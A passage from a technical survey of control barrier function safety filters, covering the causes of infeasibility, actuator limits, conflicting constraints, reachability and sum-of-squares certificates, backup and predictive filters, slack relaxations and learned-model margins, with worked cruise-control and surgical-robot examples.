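Infeasibility is *intrinsic* if there is a boundary point at which every permitted input moves the machine outwards. The set is then not controlled invariant. Neither a different α nor a different function with the same safe set can repair this, because on the boundary they all lead to the same condition. The headway set is an example. Infeasibility is *representational* if the whole boundary passes this test but the inequality has no solution somewhere inside C. In that case the set is sound, and a better choice of h or α may remove the problem. (Lin and colleagues take U to be convex. This excludes the earlier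 example of the unit disc, where the input could only be +1 or −1.)

Their one-dimensional example, with a scale factor set to 1, is

x' = x(1 − x²) + xu, |u| ≤ 1/4, C = [−1, 1].

Without an input, the state drifts outwards from zero, fastest at about x = 0.58, and stops at x = 1. There, u = −1/4 moves the state inwards, so C is controlled invariant. At some states between 0 and 1, however, the drift is stronger than the input. With h = 1 − x², for example, h = 1/2 at x² = 1/2, and h falls there at a rate of at least 0.25 whatever the input. Choosing α(h) = h/4 permits a rate of only 0.125, so the inequality has no solution. Choosing α(h) = h/2 permits a rate of 0.25, which is just enough, and the inequality also has a solution at every other state.

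With the shallower α, the program is infeasible whenever |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83. The machine is in no danger there, and in the simulation by Lin and colleagues it stays in C even while the program has no solution. Changing the barrier function can also make the program feasible. With α(h) = 3h/8, the candidate 1 − x² fails, but 1 − x⁴, which describes the same interval, is a valid barrier.

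Their second example shows why the diagnosis should come first. A mass with limited acceleration moves between two walls, and the candidate barriers are its distances from the walls. It starts so fast that it hits a wall even under full braking from the start. When the program first becomes infeasible, Lin and colleagues raise the gain from 4 to 8. The program briefly becomes feasible again, but the mass still hits the wall. The repair, as for the car, is to subtract the stopping distance from the distance to each wall, which removes such starting states from the safe set.

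### How much control authority a set requires

Lin and colleagues prove that a large value of h need not be a sign of safety. One can change a valid barrier's value and gradient almost at will at any finite number of interior states, as long as the new values are positive, and still have a valid barrier for the same set. They propose a measure, the *invariance authority demand*, that depends only on the set, the equations of motion and the actuators.

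The demand at a boundary point is the smallest factor by which one could scale the input limits and still keep the machine in the set. If the drift pushes outwards at speed a and the best full-strength input pushes inwards at speed b, the demand is a/b. It is zero if the drift does not push outwards, and infinite if it does and the input has no effect. The demand of the set is the supremum of these values over its boundary. The set is controlled invariant exactly when its demand is at most 1.

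For the headway set, the drift lowers h at the rate v and full braking raises it at 1.8·6 = 10.8 m/s. The demand is v/10.8, or 1.85 at 20 m/s, so the car would need brakes 1.85 times as strong. For the stopping-distance set, the demand is exactly 1 at every speed, so a car on the boundary has no braking in reserve. A more cautious designer could calculate the stopping distance with 4 m/s² instead of 6. The barrier D − v²/8 requires 50 m at 20 m/s, and its demand is 2/3, which leaves a third of the braking for a wet road or for a margin in the inequality.

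There is also a mathematical reason for keeping some reserve. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) defines a control barrier function with a strict inequality (> instead of ≥). The original stopping-distance barrier does not satisfy the strict inequality on its boundary, but the cautious barrier does as long as the car is moving.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which kind of infeasibility is present may be as hard as verifying a barrier. The measure is most useful when there is a formula for the whole boundary, as there is for the car.

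### Two effects of a steeper gain

In the one-dimensional example, a steeper α restored feasibility. Kim describes the opposite effect, in which a steep α lets the machine approach the boundary quickly and stop late, which takes more force and may require an input beyond the limits. The two claims are compatible because the gain can affect the inequality at a given state, the states the machine reaches, and sometimes the set itself.

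On a fixed set, a larger γ relaxes the inequality in the interior but not on the boundary, so the filter acts later, as in the example of the car behind slower traffic. By then the car may need to brake harder than it can. Suppose it cruises at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle under the headway filter. With γ = 0.5, it starts braking at 76 m and never needs more than 3.9 m/s². With γ = 2, it starts at 46 m, and 0.9 seconds later it needs 6.8 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The set is intrinsically infeasible in both cases, but the lower gain kept the car away from the states where its brakes are too weak. With the stopping-distance barrier, both gains are feasible throughout the set.

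In the high-order construction, the first gain is part of the definition of the certified set. For h = D and a stationary vehicle, ψ₁ = −v + γ₁D, so the set contains only speeds up to γ₁D. A steeper γ₁ admits faster cars. The earlier limit on the acceleration becomes

u ≤ −(γ₁ + γ₂)v + γ₁γ₂D,

and at the highest certified speed, v = γ₁D, the right side is −γ₁²D. The second gain has cancelled out. With 6 m/s² of braking and a distance of 100 m, γ₁² · 100 must not exceed 6, so γ₁ must stay below about 0.245 per second. The certified speed at 100 m is then 24.5 m/s. A gain of 0.5 would certify 50 m/s at that distance and require braking at 25 m/s², although a car with these brakes needs 208 m to stop from 50 m/s.

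At 25 m from the vehicle, the low gain permits only 6.1 m/s, although the brakes could stop the car from 17.3 m/s. The gain also works only up to 100 m, because γ₁²D grows with the distance, so the designer has to state a limited domain. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* leaves the braking limit out of the quadratic program in its cruise-control example, on the ground that a small enough gain will satisfy the limit. This is true for the car here over any bounded range of distances, but the designer still has to calculate the gain.

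*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gains have the same separate roles in linear systems with linear safety limits. The lower-order gains shape the certified set, and once they are fixed, raising the final gain can only relax the inequality on that set. In one example, a mass has position x₁, velocity x₂ and an acceleration limited to 2 in either direction. With the original gains, the certified set contains the state (2, −2.8), where the constraint x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 requires an acceleration of 2.6, which exceeds the limit. Halving the first gain of the two constraints that involve position alone shrinks the certified set and removes this state. A common final gain of 7/19 (about 0.37) or more then makes the filter feasible on all of the smaller set.

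Even with unlimited actuators, feasibility can fail at every gain at states where L_g h is zero. For a mass with unlimited force, Mousavi and colleagues show that h = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1 is feasible throughout its safe set for every positive gain. Changing the sign of the middle term makes it infeasible at the boundary state (1.155, −0.577), where L_g h is zero and h' is −1 whatever force the controller applies.

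### Constraints that conflict

Most machines have to satisfy several constraints at once, and an input that satisfies each one may exist without any that satisfies them all. Take the car at 20 m/s again, 40 m behind another travelling at 15 m/s. With γ = 0.5 the headway barrier requires u ≤ −1.67 m/s². Now let a lorry follow 5 m behind at a steady 22 m/s, and suppose that the designer wants the rear gap E to be at least two seconds times the closing speed:

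h₂ = E − 2(22 − v).

Here h₂ is 1 m, and with the same γ its inequality is −2 + 2u ≥ −0.5, or u ≥ 0.75 m/s². The car could satisfy either inequality alone, but not both, because it cannot brake and accelerate at the same time.

Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, gives an exact test. Write the two constraints with the input on the left:

−1.8u ≥ 3 and 2u ≥ 1.5.

The next step is to multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number, chosen so that u cancels when they are added. Dividing the first by 1.8 and the second by 2, then adding, gives 0 ≥ 1.67 + 0.75 = 2.42, which is false, so no common input exists. The lemma also guarantees that a common input exists if no such combination produces a contradiction. The test works for any number of linear constraints and inputs.

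Actuator limits add constraints of the same form. For the stationary vehicle 36 m ahead, the barrier requires −1.8u ≥ 20 and the brakes require u ≥ −6. Dividing the first inequality by 1.8 and adding the second cancels u in the same way and gives 0 ≥ 11.1 − 6 = 5.1. This is false, so no input satisfies both constraints, and the available braking is 5.1 m/s² too weak.

With a single input, the test compares the largest lower bound with the smallest upper bound. Mousavi and colleagues extend this comparison to machines with several inputs whose constraints fall into groups that each act along one direction of the input. In their aircraft model, the limits on sideslip and sideways load both act through the rudder command alone. In simulation, a filter that enforced only the roll-rate and sideslip limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. When the filter enforced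 all three limits, the load peaked at 0.00771 g.

If there are at least two inputs and they are unlimited, two constraints that are each feasible alone can conflict only where they push in exactly opposite directions. Kiss and colleagues work out the conditions for such a conflict in a filter that chooses the rate of change of the command and treats the limit on the command itself as a second barrier.

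Their analysis also shows that a margin that keeps each constraint feasible can still make a compatible pair incompatible. The margin they use shrinks to zero wherever the input has no effect, so with unlimited inputs it never makes a single feasible constraint infeasible. But if two opposed constraints are only just compatible, tightening both makes them incompatible. A margin tested on each constraint separately may therefore fail when the filter enforces them together.

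### Machines that are safe when idle

The surgical instrument has had no feasibility problem so far, because its tip stays still when the input is zero, and a machine at rest in C always satisfies the barrier inequality. Kim calls a system *passively safe* if C is forward invariant with zero input. Every system without drift, such as a robot arm whose software commands joint velocities and ignores inertia, has this property for any fixed set.

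Kim objects that researchers often state a theorem for general control-affine systems, choose a barrier from the shape of an obstacle, and report that their robot never collides, when the robot in the experiment is modelled as a point or an arm with commanded velocities. Its success is not evidence that the theorem applies to machines with inertia, where feasibility is in doubt. Kim does not count how often this happens.

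To show the difference, Kim simulated three systems: a point whose velocity the controller sets, a three-joint arm with commanded joint velocities, and a point whose acceleration the controller sets. Kim ran 100 random trials of each configuration among ten circular obstacles, comparing a barrier filter with a naive constraint that only requires the predicted position one step ahead (two steps for the acceleration-controlled point) to be collision-free.

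The first two systems never collided under either method at any gain from 1 to 5, and the program always had a solution. The third system, with an acceleration limit of 5 m/s², collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials under the naive constraint, even though that program also always had a solution. A program can remain solvable until a collision if its constraint covers only the next few hundredths of a second.

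With the high-order barrier filter, the share of trials that ended in collision depended on the gain (the same value for both stages) and on the speed limit:

| Gain | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

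The results support Kim's warning about steep gains for machines with inertia, but they do not isolate feasibility as the cause. The program became infeasible in at most 8 per cent of trials in any configuration, far fewer than the number of collisions. The theorem would have ruled out the other collisions if the inequality had held at every instant from a certified starting state, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the 0.01 s time step, the way the simulation enforces the speed limit, or starting states outside the certified set. Kim also points out that the rows of zeros do not prove that the low gains are valid.

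### When a velocity model is a fair abstraction

Arms, drones and walking robots have inertia, but many come with a fast inner controller that makes the machine follow a commanded velocity. The filter can then use the simple model and leave the forces to the inner controller. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) prove that the real machine stays safe, from a somewhat smaller set of starting states, if the difference between actual and commanded velocity shrinks exponentially at a rate λ greater than the barrier gain γ (their α).

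The reason is that a tracking error e changes h' by at most a constant times ‖e‖. If h is the distance to the obstacle, its gradient has length 1 and this constant is 1 as well. With an initial error e₀ that decays as e^(−λt), the filter guarantees

h' ≥ −γh − e₀e^(−λt).

Solving the corresponding equation shows that h never becomes negative if it starts at e₀/(λ − γ) or more. For the instrument with γ = 1 per second and an initial error of 3 mm/s, an inner controller with λ = 10 per second needs 0.33 mm of clearance at the start, and one with λ = 2 per second needs 3 mm. The clearance needed grows without limit as λ approaches γ.

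The λ in the tracking assumption is easy to confuse with the inner controller's gain K. Molnar and colleagues simulated a point with inertia whose inner controller applies the acceleration −K(actual velocity − commanded velocity), with K = 1 per second. The point avoided the obstacles for γ = 0.1 and 0.2 but hit them for 0.5 and 1, although 0.5 is less than K. This happens because the commanded velocity keeps changing as the point nears an obstacle, and this simple controller lags behind it. In a head-on approach, the distance D obeys D'' + KD' + KγD = 0. Solutions of this equation oscillate, and therefore pass through zero, when γ exceeds K/4, which is 0.25 here and matches the simulations. For an inner controller of this kind, K has to be at least four times the barrier gain γ.

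Feasibility now depends on the inner controller, since tracking at the rate λ also takes force. A drone commanded to stop within a metre cannot do so if its rotors are too weak. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) generalises the approach and states its key assumption, that a suitable link exists between the simple model's inputs and those of the full machine. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) likewise makes safety conditional on good tracking when the filter commands a more complex robot as a joystick would.

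Experiments on velocity-controlled robots are relevant evidence when the tracking is good. Molnar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway, a real drone and a real four-legged robot. The approach can still work when tracking is imperfect. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens the simple model's inequality by an amount learned from simulations of the full robot, and uses this to steer a hopping robot through cluttered surroundings.

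Even with perfect tracking, a stationary instrument is safe only while the protected vessel stays still. If the sphere around the vessel moves towards the instrument's tip at 4 mm/s and the tip's speed limit is 3 mm/s, no permitted input satisfies the inequality when the sphere and tip touch. Kim calls this motion a virtual drift, which the controller cannot influence. For a velocity-controlled robot near moving obstacles, feasibility therefore depends on an assumed upper limit on the obstacles' speed.

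## How feasibility can be established

A designer can avoid claiming too large a set by computing the largest one that the actuators can maintain. Other methods need less computation because they test a set that the designer already has, or shrink it until the actuators can maintain it. Their drawback is that they give a smaller set or restrict the equations of motion.

### Computing the largest maintainable set

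Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the standard numerical method. Suppose the rule is that l(x) must stay at zero or above. For each starting state x, the method computes V(x), the highest minimum of l that the controller can guarantee over the whole future trajectory. V(x) is zero or more exactly when some sequence of permitted inputs keeps l(x) at zero or above forever. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest controlled invariant set that the rule allows.

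The computer starts with V₀ = l on a grid of states and then repeats

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ l(x), max over u in U of V_k(x⁺) },

where x⁺ is the state that the machine reaches from x after one short time step with input u. After k rounds, V_k accounts for the next k steps, and the calculation ends when the values stop changing. If other vehicles or the wind can interfere, the maximum over inputs is followed by a minimum over everything they might do.

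For the car approaching a stationary vehicle, we can find V by hand. Take the headway rule, l = D − 1.8v, and brakes that deliver 6 m/s². The best response is to brake fully. While the speed is above 10.8 m/s, l falls even so, and below that it rises, which gives

V = D − 1.8v − (v − 10.8)²/12 above 10.8 m/s, and V = D − 1.8v below.

At 20 m/s the car needs 43.1 m, while the headway rule alone requires 36 m. V is also a valid barrier here. It never decreases under full braking, so the barrier inequality has a solution for every α. In other problems V can have kinks where it has no gradient, and the basic theorem then does not apply.

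The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 grid points, while the eight in the aircraft model of Mousavi and colleagues would need 10¹⁶. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the practical limit for computing safe sets at three or four variables, lower than the six that Hsu and colleagues allow. A grid also gives only approximate values, so a strict proof needs a bound on the error between grid points.

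### Certificates from sums of squares

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and a computer can search for such a decomposition by convex optimisation. Sum-of-squares programming uses this to prove that an inequality holds at infinitely many states without checking points on a grid.

The one-dimensional system of Lin and colleagues, x' = x(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ 1/4, shows the idea. For h = 1 − x², the best input is −1/4. With α(h) = h/2, the amount by which this input satisfies the barrier inequality is

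h' + h/2 = 2x⁴ − 2x² + 1/2 = 2(x² − 1/2)².

This is a square, so the inequality has a solution at every x. With α(h) = h/4, the same calculation gives 2x⁴ − 1.75x² + 0.25, which is −0.12 at x = 0.6, so no certificate can exist.

With several inputs, there is usually no single best input to substitute, so *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* uses Farkas' lemma. Each of the lemma's nonnegative multipliers is written as a square, y², so that polynomial equations and inequalities describe the set of pairs (x, y) that produce a contradiction. Feasibility throughout C means that this set is empty. To prove that it is empty, the solver looks for an expression that is a sum of squares, and so never negative, but would have to be −1 or less at any point of the set.

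The method requires polynomial equations of motion and linear input limits. A failed search does not prove that the barrier is invalid, because some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. The certificate may instead need a higher degree, which requires more computation. For a machine with eight state variables and two inputs, where each input has an upper and a lower limit, the problem has five multipliers and therefore thirteen variables. A certificate of degree 8 then involves a matrix with 2,380 rows.

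*Verification Framework* keeps the degree of each barrier low by covering a complicated safe region with several simple sets, each with its own barrier. The filter enforces one barrier at a time. When the best permitted input satisfies the current barrier's inequality by no more than a small threshold, the filter switches to a barrier whose inequality can be satisfied by at least a second, larger threshold. The gap between the two thresholds forces the machine to travel some minimum distance between switches, so the filter cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time. In the experiments, the union of the sets gave a larger safe region than single barriers of high degree.

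### Exact answers for linear systems

When the equations of motion, safety limits and input limits are all linear, feasibility can be established without searching for a polynomial certificate. For constraints that act along a few independent input directions, Mousavi and colleagues describe the feasible states directly by comparing lower and upper bounds. These bounds are linear in the state, so the comparison gives a finite list of linear inequalities. Actuator limits that are separate intervals along the same directions add more bounds.

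A linear function on a bounded polygon takes its smallest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. In the earlier example, the minimum gain of 7/19 comes from the corner (2.5, −1.75) of the reduced set. There, the limit x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 requires u ≥ 1.75 − 1.75γ, and the limit x₁ − 3x₂ + 6 ≥ 0 requires 3u ≤ 13.75γ − 1.75. Both can hold only if γ ≥ 7/19. If the gain cancels out of such a comparison and the comparison fails, no choice of final gain can make the design feasible.

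The number of corners can grow exponentially with dimension (a box in eight dimensions has 256). Mousavi and colleagues therefore also give a linear program that derives each feasibility inequality from those that define the region. The final gains enter this program linearly, so it can choose them too. The filter stays feasible and the machine stays safe for all time if the certificate covers the whole set, the nominal controller is Lipschitz, and the filter's objective function suits the constraint directions. This result holds for the linear model. Their aircraft test used a nonlinear simulation, and they count it only as empirical validation.

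### Cutting the set down to the actuators

For a nonlinear machine with too many variables for a grid, designers often keep the formula for h and remove the states where the actuators are too weak. With a linear α, these are the states where the reserve

b(x) = max over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] + γh(x)

is negative. Removing them creates a new boundary, b = 0, and the actuators have to hold that one as well.

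Input-constrained barriers handle the new boundary conservatively by replacing the maximum over inputs with the minimum, called b₁. Where b₁ is zero or more, every permitted input satisfies the inequality for h, so the filter only has to keep b₁ from becoming negative. If every state where h and b₁ are both nonnegative has a permitted input that satisfies a barrier inequality for b₁, the set of those states is controlled invariant. Otherwise, the designer repeats the step with b₁ in place of h, but the process is not guaranteed to end at a useful set.

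Suppose the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and γ = 0.5. For the headway barrier and a stationary vehicle, b₁ = 0.5h − v − 5.4, and under full braking b₁' = 11.4 − 0.5v. The construction therefore works at speeds up to 22.8 m/s. A separate speed limit can keep the car within that range, since braking helps satisfy both the limit and the barrier constraint. At 20 m/s the construction requires a distance of 86.8 m, about twice the necessary 43.1 m, because it leaves room for full acceleration at that moment.

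Using b, the reserve under the best input, is less conservative. For the car, b = 0.5h − v + 10.8. Full braking raises b at the same rate as b₁, so the speed range is the same, but the minimum distance at 20 m/s drops to 54.4 m. Raising γ shortens this distance further but lowers the top speed, which is 10.8 + 6/γ.

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, start from the best-input reserve b and enforce b ≥ 0 with a second barrier inequality. This inequality may conflict with the first one and the actuator limits together, and preventing that may take an endless series of further constraints. They avoid this by choosing the gains so that the second inequality becomes the first one plus a remainder φ(x). As long as φ(x) ≥ 0, any input that satisfies the first inequality also satisfies the second.

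The controller must also keep φ nonnegative. Xiao and colleagues prove that one further barrier inequality can do this without conflict if zero is a permitted input, φ starts at zero or more and never falls when the input u is zero, and the effect of u on φ is a positive multiple of its effect on the original constraint. The two conditions on u then define parallel half-spaces that face the same way, so whichever is tighter implies the other. They acknowledge that for a general machine there may be no function φ with these properties. If there are several safety constraints, their added conditions must not conflict either.

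### The cruise-control test

Adaptive cruise control does have such a function. Xiao and colleagues require a gap of at least 10 m and use the high-order construction with gains γ₁ and γ₂. Leaving out air and rolling resistance, the earlier condition on the acceleration becomes

u ≤ A(x), with A(x) = (γ₁ + γ₂)(w − v) + γ₁γ₂(D − 10).

If the brakes deliver at most B, the program has a solution when A + B ≥ 0. Enforcing this with gain γ₁ + γ₂ gives

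u ≤ A(x) + φ(x), with φ(x) = B − (v − w)γ₁γ₂/(γ₁ + γ₂).

The distance has cancelled out of φ, and φ ≥ 0 is simply a speed limit:

v ≤ w + B(γ₁ + γ₂)/(γ₁γ₂).

In the simulation, the car started at 6 m/s, 100 m behind another car travelling at a constant 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). Its desired speed was 24 m/s, and its brakes could slow it at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). With gains of 1 and 2, the speed limit was 19.8 m/s, and without the added constraint the quadratic program became infeasible once the car exceeded that limit. With the constraint, the program stayed solvable for every pair of gains tested, although the car could not reach its desired speed in these runs. Gains of 0.5 and 1 raised the limit to 25.7 m/s, and the car reached 24 m/s.

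The proof that the program stays solvable assumes that it is solvable at the start and that the car ahead holds its speed. The first assumption can fail even when the car obeys the speed limit and lies in the set of the high-order barrier. With the last pair of gains, a car at 24 m/s, 30.3 m behind the other, does both, but A is −5.0 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, so the program has no solution. The car is in no danger, since it can shed its excess speed in 13 m. The second assumption fails when the car ahead brakes. Its deceleration is then subtracted from A and the speed limit falls, so φ can decrease even with zero input.

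Xiao and colleagues also tested the braking-distance barrier on the same task and report that its program became infeasible. This is surprising because, as with the stationary vehicle, full braking keeps this barrier constant while the car is closing in, so an input should exist at every such state of the safe set. They don't explain the discrepancy. The barrier leaves no spare braking capacity, so rounding or an implementation detail may have caused the infeasibility. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the barrier.

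### Backup controllers

A *backup controller* is a simple, fixed policy for bringing the machine to safety, such as braking to a standstill. The designer proves by hand that this policy keeps the machine in a small set of states, for example the car at rest with a gap in front. At run time, the computer simulates the machine carrying out the learned controller's proposal for one step and then switching to the backup. If the simulated trajectory satisfies the rule and ends in the small set, the filter lets the proposal through. Otherwise, it applies the backup, whose trajectory it verified one step earlier.

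The safe set is thus every state from which the backup succeeds within the simulated time. Nobody has to write down a formula for it, and no optimisation can fail. Its size depends on the backup. One that brakes at 6 m/s² reproduces the largest maintainable set for the car, while one that brakes at a gentler 4 m/s² needs 56.5 m at 20 m/s. The distances that the different methods demand at this speed, for the headway rule and a stationary vehicle, are:

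| Method | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Headway rule alone (brakes too weak) | 36.0 m |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | 43.1 m |
| Backup braking at 6 m/s² | 43.1 m |
| Best-input reserve, γ = 0.5 | 54.4 m |
| Backup braking at 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Input-constrained barrier, γ = 0.5 | 86.8 m |

Switching abruptly to the backup makes the ride rough. Backup barriers make it smoother by imposing the barrier inequality on every state of the simulated trajectory, which requires computing how each of those states depends on the present one. The backup input itself may not satisfy all these inequalities for a given α, so this method needs its own feasibility check. For example, if α(h) = γh and h reaches zero along the trajectory as (t − 1)², it falls at the rate 2√h, which exceeds γh close to zero, however large γ is.

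A *predictive safety filter* replaces the fixed policy with a plan that the computer optimises at each step. The plan must obey the state and input limits for N steps and end in a small set where a known controller can keep the system. Among such plans, the computer chooses one whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal. Wabersich and Zeilinger recall that this planning problem, once solvable, stays solvable, because at the next step the rest of the old plan is still valid and the known controller supplies one more input at the end. The argument requires an exact model or a known bound on the disturbances, and a computer fast enough to solve the problem at every step.

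### Relaxing the constraint with slack

A gust of wind, a sensor fault or an error in the model can put even a verified machine at a state where the program has no solution. The commonest remedy is a slack variable s ≥ 0, which weakens the inequality to

h' ≥ −α(h) − s,

together with a penalty on s in the objective. A large enough s always satisfies the inequality, so the program is solvable within the actuator limits at every state. The barrier theorem survives only while s is zero. If s stays below some bound s̄ and α is linear, the earlier proof shows that h can fall no lower than −s̄/γ. For the car 36 m from a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, full braking needs a slack of 9.2 m/s at first and less afterwards, so with γ = 0.5 the bound is −18.4 m. In fact the car breaks the headway rule by 7 m.

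With a badly chosen slack penalty, the safety theorem may no longer apply even where the original program has a solution. In the example with the car ahead travelling at 15 m/s, the filter had to change a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² into braking at 1.67 m/s². If the objective is (u − 1)² + s², it brakes at only 1.04 m/s², because a smaller correction with a little slack gives a lower objective value than the full correction. In an emergency, the same trade-off can leave most of the available braking unused. With the stationary vehicle 36 m ahead, a proposed acceleration of zero and a penalty of 0.1s², the car brakes at 2.7 m/s² although 6 m/s² is available.

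A penalty proportional to s avoids this if its weight is large enough (about 3 in the first case). Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a cleaner method with two steps. The computer first finds the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable, then fixes that slack and finds the input closest to the proposal. When the original constraints have a solution, this method returns the same input as the unrelaxed filter and keeps that filter's guarantee.

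### An adjustable decay rate

Optimal-decay barriers relax the inequality by a factor instead of a sum. The program chooses ω along with the input and enforces

h' ≥ −ωα(h),

with a penalty for moving ω away from its usual value. Strictly inside the safe set α(h) is positive, so a large enough ω always makes the program solvable, whatever the actuator limits. On the boundary α(h) is zero, ω has no effect, and Nagumo's condition remains in full. This is the important difference from slack, which gives way on the boundary too.

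Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* that this relaxation preserves the theorem when the inputs are unlimited. The designer needs to check only that the drift raises h at the boundary states where L_g h is zero. The program then has a solution at every state of C, the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz if the functions that enter it are, and C is forward invariant. Because ω may differ from state to state, the earlier counterexample with an unbounded invariant set no longer applies.

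Their example is a mass between walls at x = −1 and x = 1, driven by an unlimited force. With both gains at 2, the high-order construction gives h = 2(1 − x²) − 2xx'. At the midpoint, h is 2 and falls at the rate 2x'², regardless of the force. The usual inequality lets h fall at a rate of at most 4 there, so it has no solution at speeds above 1.41. Raising the gain raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. At a speed of 1.5, setting ω = 1.125 is enough to make the optimal-decay inequality solvable. In the simulations, the usual filter's force was unbounded and discontinuous near the midpoint, while the optimal-decay filter's force stayed moderate. Ong and colleagues also used the method to keep a simulated satellite between two orbital radii for two days.

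They say the main limitation of their results is the assumption of unlimited inputs, and that the 2021 work that introduced the method for limited inputs established feasibility only in the interior. What the method can achieve in the interior depends on the cause of the infeasibility. In the one-dimensional example of Lin and colleagues, where only the choice of α caused it, ω = 2 makes the program solvable on the whole interval, within the input limits. For the headway set, the set itself is the cause. A car at 20 m/s needs ω = 18.4 with 1 m of headway left and 184 with 0.1 m, and no value works on the boundary, so a rapidly growing ω can at least serve as a warning. The solver keeps returning full braking until about a tenth of a second after the 1 m state, and then it reports failure.

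### Predictive recovery

Relaxing a predictive filter's constraints makes its optimization problem solvable from every state, but does not guarantee that the machine will return to satisfying the original constraints. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint three steps from now. One step later, the rest of that plan still violates the constraint by the same amount, now two steps ahead, so the total violation need not shrink.

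Wabersich and Zeilinger address this by making the state constraints slightly stricter with each step into the future. A predicted state then faces a looser constraint as it comes closer in time, and violates it by less. They also place a control barrier function on the last predicted state, which draws the end of the plan towards the small safe set when the plan cannot reach it in N steps. They never relax the actuator limits. They prove that the smallest total violation is itself a discrete-time barrier function if the weight on the final slack is large enough. A machine that starts in a bounded region around the safe set converges to the safe set if no new disturbance arrives. Once inside, it needs no slack and obeys all constraints.

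The usual guarantee holds inside the set. By the theorem, a system that starts outside the set but within the region will return to the set. There is no deadline for the return, and the violation in the meantime is limited only by the bound that defines the region. This is useful when the machine can recover after violating a constraint, but of little use when a car is about to hit a wall. In the vehicle example, a car travelling at about 5 m/s should stay within 2 m of the centre line. Plans reach 2.5 seconds ahead, and in the simulations the car returned from every starting state tested at the extremes of the region.

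The scheme solves two optimisation problems at each step, although the first can run while the learned controller is still computing its proposal. Designing the terminal barrier for a nonlinear machine also requires finding the global solution to optimisation problems that may have many local solutions. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest random restarts, which find the global solution with high probability, so in practice the certificate may depend on a numerical search that could miss it.

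### What has to be written down

The formula for h is not enough to check the feasibility assumption. An engineer who claims the assumption holds should also state the following, illustrated here for the car approaching a stationary vehicle.

- The domain is the set of states for which the claim holds, with its limits. For the best-input reserve with γ = 0.5, these are the states with h ≥ 0, 0.5h ≥ v − 10.8 and a speed of at most 22.8 m/s.
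- The input limits must be those that the machine can deliver under the worst conditions in the domain. If a wet road reduces the braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the smallest maintainable distance at 20 m/s rises from 43.1 to 56.5 m, and a filter designed for the dry road will allow states from which the car cannot keep the headway rule.
- The environment's worst behaviour belongs in the inequality along with the machine's own equations. Here the vehicle ahead never moves. If it could reverse towards the car, or if a moving one could brake, the claim would need an upper limit on that speed or deceleration.
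- The action on infeasibility needs its own analysis. Even with full braking on a dry road, a car that starts 30 m away at 20 m/s hits the vehicle at 6.3 m/s.

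## Which parts are learned and what margin each needs

The feasibility checks so far treat the equations of motion, the barrier function and the machine's current state as exact. In practice, a neural network may supply any of these, as well as the nominal controller, and the effect of its errors depends on which of these it supplies.

Errors in the nominal controller, or policy, do not affect the filter's safety check, so a sound filter keeps even a badly trained policy safe. If the filter uses wrong numbers from a learned model, barrier or perception system, it can solve its quadratic program correctly and still send an unsafe input.

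| Learned part | What can go wrong | Where the margin enters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It proposes an unsafe input | Nowhere, because the filter corrects the proposal |
| Equations of motion | The filter miscalculates h' | The barrier inequality, tightened by ‖∇h‖r |
| Perception | The filter uses the wrong state | The inequality must hold at every state the machine might be in |
| Barrier | The claimed safe set contains unsafe states | The level of h, raised above zero |

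### Errors in the equations of motion

Suppose that the true motion is x' = f(x) + g(x)u + Δ, where f and g are the learned functions and Δ is their error, with a length of at most r. By the chain rule, the error adds ∇h·Δ to h'. The worst case is an error that points directly against the gradient, which lowers h' by ‖∇h‖r. The filter therefore enforces

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) + ‖∇h(x)‖r,

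and the true h' then satisfies the original inequality. An error in g is multiplied by the input, so r has to cover the largest permitted input too.

When the surgical instrument is 6 mm from the centre of the protected sphere, ‖∇h‖ is 12 mm. If the tip's velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.2 mm/s, the margin is 2.4 mm²/s, and the filter lowers the permitted inward speed by the same 0.2 mm/s, from 0.92 to 0.72 mm/s.

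For the car, the general formula gives a slightly larger margin than necessary. The stopping-distance barrier h = D − v²/12 has the gradient (1, −v/6). If only the acceleration is uncertain, by 1 m/s², then h' is wrong by at most v/6, or 3.3 m/s at 20 m/s. The general formula gives 3.5 m/s because it also allows for an error in the distance equation, even though that equation is exact. When the error acts through the input, as it does here, a designer can use ‖L_g h‖ instead of ‖∇h‖.

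### Errors in the estimated state

A camera or radar gives an estimate x̂, and the true state lies somewhere in a set around it. The direct remedy is to require

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x in that set.

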